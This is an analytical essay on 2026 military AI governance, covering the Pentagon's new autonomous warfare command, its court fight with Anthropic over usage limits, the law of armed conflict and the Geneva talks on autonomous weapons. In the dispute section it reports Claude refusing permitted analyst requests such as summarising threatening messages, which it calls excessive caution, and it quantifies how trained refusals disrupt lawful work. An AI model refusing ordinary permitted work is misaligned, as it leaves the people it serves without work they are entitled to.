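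The House and Senate still had to agree on a common text, and none appears to have been published by early December. Congress also faced a government shutdown deadline of 11 December and had few working days left for spending or policy bills, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. If negotiators run out of time, they may prefer the shorter House language on autonomy because it leaves less to argue about, and the Pentagon would still write most of the rules that bind it.

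### A new command and a smaller test office

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September is meant to bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. A team called Project Agincourt is designing it. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader on leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit. According to the memo of 30 November obtained by Vincent, the command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

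The memo set three earlier deadlines. By 4 December the team was to send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics. The team was to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the year, and the Pentagon was to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

How much the Pentagon can do without Congress is uncertain. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig argues in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that it may need legislation for its planned budget and buying powers. The Senate would also have to confirm its commander. If no law is passed, the memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate powers he already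 holds. The Senate committee's bill would authorise such a command, so if the bill fails, one route to setting up the command would be lost along with the new safeguards.

A single command could improve human control by training operators to a common standard and sharing reports of failures. The services now develop drones separately, and one service's lessons may take months to reach another. But the command's official mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Its leaders will be able to measure success by the number of drones and the cost of each, but will have no comparable measure of how well people supervise them.

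The published plans do not remove the senior review of autonomous weapons. The three reviewers would sit outside the new command, so they would be somewhat independent of its targets for speed. However, they would depend on test results, and according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds, though Congress can reject the cut.

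This office approves the operational test plans of major weapon programmes and judges whether the results are good enough. The services carry out many of the tests themselves, so a two-thirds cut would not necessarily reduce test flights by two-thirds. If it did, a programme that could have run 30,000 trials would run only 10,000. If no trial failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

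Losing independent scrutiny may matter more than the number of flights. A service that has spent years on a drone has reasons to test it in good weather against a familiar enemy, so someone independent needs to ask for tests in rain and under jamming. Under the directive, the office also oversees data collection after a weapon enters service. The Senate text would give the office more duties in the same year that the Pentagon proposes to shrink it.

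### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of language models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It developed a version, Claude Gov, that could handle more national security work, but still barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

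The company gave different reasons for the two limits. It argued that present AI models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, a problem that better models might solve. It objected to surveillance on the grounds that using AI on a large scale could threaten Americans' privacy. More capable models would increase that threat.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy on the terms AI vendors must accept. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that he insisted Anthropic allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. The two sides could not agree, and in February the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Trump also tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

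The Pentagon's complaints went beyond the two limits. The court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary. The two limits do not explain a refusal to summarise a threatening message for an analyst, who is not operating an autonomous weapon. Such a refusal looks more like excessive caution by the model. After a disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad, officials also worried more that Claude might fail them when they needed it.

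Anthropic's limit on weapons was narrower than people often suggested in public debate. Its ban on fully autonomous weapons concerned the last step of an attack, but much of the risk to human control comes earlier. Claude reportedly helped Maven propose targets in the war with Iran, which the ban does not forbid as long as a person approves each strike. An officer who approved 1,000 proposals without reading them might still comply.

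The limit may also have restricted little of what the Pentagon was doing at the time. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But according to the revised targeting doctrine, future wars may require completely autonomous systems, so officials had reason to resist a limit that could restrict them later.

### Two laws and two rulings

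The Pentagon issued designations under two supply-chain laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, winning one case and losing the other.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found the first designation unlawful. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. She also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

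On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation is broader and covers risks from "any person", adversary or not. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform national security work. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms.

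Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the majority had read "manipulate" more broadly than Congress intended. Her objection matters to other suppliers because most commercial software restricts its users in some way. Under a broad reading, a radio designed to stop transmitting near hospitals might count as a supply-chain risk, even if its maker had a humane reason for the restriction.

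The two rulings can stand together because they interpret different laws, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. The panel delayed when its decision takes effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

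The appeals court held that the Pentagon may treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk. That does not mean the restrictions are unwise, and neither court decided whether a language model is fit to choose targets.

### The case for elected authority

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but they have no say in who runs an AI company. A firm that makes artillery shells does not choose what the army fires at. If AI suppliers could choose, their executives would be making decisions about war that the Constitution gives to the president and Congress.

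Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Suppose an operation uses one company's model to read intercepted messages, another's to plan routes and a third's to draft orders. If each supplier has its own list of forbidden uses, the planners have to satisfy all three, and one refusal can hold up the whole operation. A supplier might also change its list when it gets a new chief executive.

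However, "any lawful use" gives the Pentagon more discretion than the phrase suggests. The law of war applies to every attack, but the detailed American limits on autonomous weapons come mostly from Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon wrote that directive, can waive the review it requires and is under orders to revise it. Until Congress passes its own rules, a promise to stay within the law is largely a promise to follow the department's current policy. The argument from democracy would be stronger if elected legislators had set the limits.

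The argument also supports control over how the military uses what it buys, which is different from a power to make a company sell. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. The designation went further and stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

### The case for a supplier's refusal

A supplier may know better than its customer where a product fails. An engineer who has tested a bridge cable to ten tonnes should refuse to certify it for fifteen, even if the customer is a government and the load would be lawful. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons is similar. In the planning experiments, several leading models changed their answers when researchers repeated the same question. This gives some support to Anthropic's doubts, though the experiments did not test target recognition.

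Companies have refused military work before. When Google withdrew from Project Maven, Palantir took it over. A refusal does not give a company a veto over policy as long as other suppliers can do the work, but it forces the government to find a willing supplier, which at least makes officials consider the objection.

Competition also weakens the supplier's case. Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT were all on the Pentagon's AI portal by the end of August, and the June memorandum directs agencies to buy from multiple vendors. Their presence suggests that the other laboratories reached workable terms with the Pentagon, but it does not show what each contract permits. If rivals accept uses that Anthropic refuses, its limits protect its own conscience and reputation more than anyone on a battlefield, and the military might end up with a less reliable model.

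A company's judgment can also be wrong or self-interested. The company may call a use unsafe to avoid bad publicity, or keep a limit long after the technology has improved. A limit based on reliability should therefore come with a test for lifting it, such as a maximum failure rate in trials run by an independent body. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must be confident AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Anthropic would presumably agree with that standard, but disagree about who decides when a model has met it.

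### Which limits leave commanders in control

Suppliers can restrict a model in several ways, and some leave commanders with much more certainty than others.

| Kind of limit | What a commander faces | How NSPM-11 bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The contract forbids a use | The rule is known in advance, and the model keeps working | No technical power to disable, though it may conflict with other policy |
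| The model has been trained to refuse | It may also refuse lawful requests that resemble forbidden ones | Could count as a power to prevent use |
| The supplier can switch the model off | It may stop during an operation | Forbidden |
| The supplier can update the model | It may behave differently from the version that passed its tests | Forbidden without government knowledge and approval |

Trained refusals disrupt work even when they are rare. If a model refuses one lawful request in 200 and a headquarters makes 2,000 requests a day, staff will meet ten refusals a day. Sending the refused requests to a second supplier's model with the same refusal rate would cut this to one every 20 days if the two models refused independently. But both might refuse the same violent message, so the second model would help less. Staff also need a way to do the job without either model.

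A contractual limit avoids these surprises, but the supplier may be unable to enforce it. If the Pentagon runs Claude on a classified network, Anthropic may not see how officers use it. It would have to take the department's word or build the limit into the model, and the appeals court treated built-in restrictions as a reason to exclude the company. As a compromise, the supplier could provide a fixed version of the model that it cannot alter or switch off, and an inspector with a security clearance could check how the military uses it. The Pentagon would know that the supplier could not interfere during operations, and the supplier would learn of a breach in time to refuse the next contract.

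Congress could also settle part of the dispute by passing the Senate's rules on supervision and intervention into law. "Any lawful use" would then have to comply with those rules, so a supplier would have less reason to write its own limits on autonomous weapons. The surveillance dispute would remain, because the protections against domestic surveillance in the committee's text are less specific than those in the rival Democratic proposals.

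## International law and the negotiations on autonomous weapons

Commanders remain bound by the law of armed conflict even if Congress changes American policy or a company rewrites its contract. The law's main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States and Israel have not joined, but they accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The rules do not mention software, but they apply to the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, whether a person or software suggested the target.

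### Applying the law to a recommended target

Suppose targeting software recommends a strike on a warehouse in a town. It labels the building an ammunition store with 95 per cent probability and estimates that two civilians are inside. An officer must decide whether to approve the strike.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target a building only if it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building has a military use, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to treat it as civilian. The Pentagon's law of war manual adopted a similar presumption in 2023. Neither text specifies, as a percentage, how certain the attacker must be to overcome the presumption. If a system listed 1,000 buildings as military objectives, each with an accurate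 confidence score of 95 per cent, about 50 would be wrongly labelled, and the attacker could not identify them from the scores alone.

The rule of precautions requires a commander planning a strike on a warehouse to do everything feasible to verify the target. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If a drone could look at the warehouse within ten minutes and nothing makes the strike urgent, she has little excuse for skipping the check. She must also choose a weapon and a time that reduce the harm to civilians, for example by waiting until the workers have gone home. Software that compares only the available aircraft would not suggest waiting.

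What is feasible is less clear when an armed force sets its own pace. A headquarters that decides to hit 1,000 targets in a day may leave its staff no time for checks that would have been easy at 100 a day. The protocol does not directly address whether a force can reduce its legal duties by speeding up its software, though it would be strange if it could.

Attackers must continue to take precautions after launch, and must call off a strike if they learn that the target is civilian. A drone without a radio link cannot receive an order to abort. Its commander therefore has to set limits before launch, and may have to choose another weapon if civilians are likely to arrive.

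The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It sets no fixed ratio. Suppose software estimates that a strike on a warehouse would kill two civilians. Those deaths might be lawful if the warehouse supplies an attack due the next morning, but excessive if it holds a few crates of old cartridges. The officer deciding on the strike also needs to know how the software produced its estimate. If it counts mobile phones, it will miss young children who don't carry one. If the screen shows only the word "proportionate", someone else has already decided how to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage.

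Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This clearly covers a drone that selects its own targets. A program that recommends a warehouse as a target is a harder case because it is not a weapon, but a state could review it as part of a method of warfare. Lawyers who examine only the missile will not check how old the target data are. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to conduct such reviews regularly, and they seldom publish the results.

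### Who answers when a machine is wrong

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon could kill unlawfully without anyone being fairly to blame, because the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) extends this worry to battle-management software made up of AI agents, whose interactions can produce behaviour that nobody programmed.

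A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier fires a rifle or switches on a drone, and a court need not find an individual guilty first. However, an honest and reasonable mistake may not break the law, and victims can rarely bring a foreign state to court. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal responsibility.

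Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. The doctrine can be applied when people misuse an autonomous system. For example, a colonel who knows that his officers approve targets without looking at them, and lets them continue, could be liable for crimes that result. The doctrine is hard to apply when only the software was at fault, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

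Guilt for a war crime usually requires intent or knowledge. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person must generally mean to cause the harm or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness. A commander who launches a drone that mistakes buses for launchers in half its attacks can hardly claim ignorance. But if the drone makes that mistake once in 500 attacks and she orders ten attacks, the chance that it hits a bus is about 2 per cent. She has taken a risk, but she does not know that civilians will die.

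Her defence ministry is in another position. If its forces make 1,000 such attacks, the chance of at least one hit on a bus is:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

Officials can therefore foresee a death that no single commander could, so a duty to test, limit and correct the weapon would do most good if it fell on them. Foreseeing such a death does not make them criminals, since any large military campaign will foreseeably include some mistakes.

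Sparrow's claim of a responsibility gap is thus too broad for states but partly right for individuals. The gap also arises when people make the final decision, as when a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado and the American investigation found no negligence. Autonomy can widen the gap by dividing a decision among programmers, testers, suppliers and commanders, each of whom contributes too little to be guilty. A government could narrow it by naming one officer who must answer for each system's settings and by keeping records of those settings.

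### What the experts agreed in September

International talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible instrument, and adopted its report on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirm that the law of armed conflict applies, and require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance. Users must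 be able to understand how the weapon will work and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Other elements cover reducing risks and assigning responsibility.

According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that only a system's capability determines whether it is an autonomous weapon, whatever its designers intended. This settles a question that has troubled American policy. The group also distinguished, much as the American directive does, between a particular formation, which people select, and a class of targets, from which the weapon selects. But the directive defines semi-autonomous weapons by intended use, so a drone that could choose targets but normally waits for approval might be semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under the group's description.

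This agreement is weaker than it appears. Colombia wanted future talks to build on the chair's spoken explanation as well as the report, which suggests that the written text may not be clear enough on its own. Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. The phrase, read literally, requires only the judgment to be human, although France described the control as human too.

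The text also became weaker in the last days of the talks. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had already dropped a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked weakening existing duties. Switzerland called the remaining draft the minimum basis for further work and warned against cutting more. The final version nevertheless omitted references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening to several states, including Russia and the United States.

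These losses seriously weaken human control. Commanders must be able to predict a weapon's effects to limit them, and investigators must be able to trace a strike to assign blame for it. The requirement that users understand a weapon's likely effects partly overlaps with what was lost, but a state could satisfy it with a training course, whereas traceability would require the weapon to keep records.

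### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's report. A less ambitious proposal set a deadline of 2028 and had clear majority support early in the week.

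*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, including how the wording changed. Løvold supports a treaty, so his judgments about motives deserve some caution.

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
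| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States also opposed a specific mandate for a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Before the conference, American diplomats had asked for more meetings each year, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

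The experts now have two years to develop an instrument. According to Anews, they may, but need not, recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a treaty remained possible.

Whether the mandate says "negotiate" probably matters less than the dispute over the word suggests. Even under a mandate to negotiate, Russia or the United States could have blocked the finished treaty, because adopting it also requires consensus. But the treaty's supporters lost a commitment to aim for binding rules, which would have made later obstruction harder to explain.

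Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 states that considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. According to reports from the November conference, around 100 states favoured binding rules. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states voted in October for a resolution that called for negotiations. A year earlier, 156 states had supported the committee's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). These resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for one while resisting a treaty in Geneva.

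Supporters have another route within the convention. Article 8 allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out. That takes 65 of the 128 parties, fewer than already favour negotiations. But under the article, the conference would adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so one country could still veto it. The alternative is a treaty outside the convention, like those on landmines and cluster bombs. Nobody could veto it, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Members could also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

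### China, Britain, Ukraine, Israel and the Red Cross

China's position is more open than Russia's, but vague about what it would ban. In September, China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To count as unacceptable, a weapon had to have all of several features, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it evolves by itself. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban might apply to almost no real systems.

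Britain has accepted stronger language on control than the United States has. In 2025 it supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Israel, Russia and the United States opposed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia thought the phrase too subjective, and the United States said that existing law contained no such requirement. But in September Britain asked only for a mandate with broad support and did not call for treaty negotiations.

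Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that cites The Guardian. Yet Ukraine is testing weapons that select targets independently. It may expect a protocol to regulate such weapons without banning them, and it would not be bound until it ratified one. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the proposal for binding rules, according to a Reuters report summarised by Khaama Press.

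In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed that states negotiate a binding treaty in 2027. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This limit would rule out warehouses as targets, because a warehouse becomes a military objective only through its use, which a drone's sensor can rarely establish.

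### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that the law of armed conflict already applies in full, that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. A sound argument supports the first claim. An unlawful attack is unlawful however the weapon finds its target, and a general rule still applies when engineers invent a new sensor. A ban on a loosely defined technology could also prohibit systems that protect civilians from missiles.

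Singapore would like binding rules eventually, but said that a treaty would hardly be effective unless the states that build and use these weapons joined it. India was concerned that new rules might stigmatise useful technology and hold back research.

Supporters of new rules argue that the existing ones are vague. One commander might let a drone search for and attack rocket launchers for ten minutes over an empty valley, while another lets the same drone do so for twelve hours over farmland. Both could claim to have taken feasible precautions, and each government would judge its own officer. A treaty could require a time limit, a geographic boundary and a working means of stopping the attack. Austria warned that without common rules, national interpretations would multiply and weaken the law.

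The convention's history partly supports this argument. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. With a specific ban, they did not have to argue in each case about whether blindness counted as unnecessary suffering. However, few armies depended on blinding lasers, while many now believe they need autonomy to survive jamming and attacks by large numbers of drones.

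Checking compliance would also be difficult. If the definition depends on capability, a software update could turn a permitted drone into a restricted one with no change visible to an inspector from outside. Türkiye has said that the September report must not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. A rule about records might be easier to enforce, because investigators could ask for the log after a disputed strike, and even a refusal would be informative.

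The case for relying on existing law is strongest after an attack, when a court can judge whether it was lawful. The case is weaker on what a commander must do beforehand, which determines whether humans keep control. Russia would let each state decide what a commander must do, so the same wording could permit both the ten-minute search and the twelve-hour one.

### Commitments that reach beyond weapons

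The Geneva talks do not cover most of the software that armed forces use. *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the GGE on LAWS, described an autonomous weapon as a single system of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target by itself. Targeting software might fit that description if it could launch a missile without a person's approval. A program that recommends a target and waits for an officer's decision would not, and neither would a planning assistant or software that forecasts stock levels.

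Existing law applies to some of these systems indirectly. Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations, which include troop movements as well as attacks. A planner who accepts a recommended supply route past a crowded hospital must therefore consider the risk that the convoy will draw fire. The First Geneva Convention allows wounded people to be given priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons. It does not mention evacuation robots, but software that put soldiers likely to return to duty ahead of those likely to die would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

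Voluntary commitments cover a wider range of military uses of AI than the negotiations on autonomous weapons do. The most specific is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have produced broader statements, and NATO has its own principles.

| Commitment | What it adds for supply, planning and decision support | Who has endorsed it |
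|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Defined uses, testing, auditable methods, training against automation bias, and the ability to switch systems off | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States, Britain, Israel and Ukraine, but not China or Russia |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | A general call for responsible military AI under human responsibility | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
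| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Human involvement, risk assessment and safeguards for military AI in general | About 60 states, but not China |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Further principles on responsibility, testing and training | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and reduction of bias | All NATO members |

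The Political Declaration would do the most to help the officer who has thirty seconds to approve a convoy route. Her government has promised to train her to understand the software's limits and to test the software for the task she uses it for. But the declaration does not set a minimum time for a decision, provide for inspections or give her the right to refuse a recommendation. The fall in support at A Coruña also suggests that the largest military powers are becoming less willing to make even unenforceable promises.

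The NATO principles show how far a government's own policy can differ from the international rules it will accept. In 2021 the United States and its allies agreed that their military AI should be reliable, explainable and traceable. In September 2026 the experts in Geneva removed all three ideas from their report on weapons, and the United States was among the states pressing for a weaker text.
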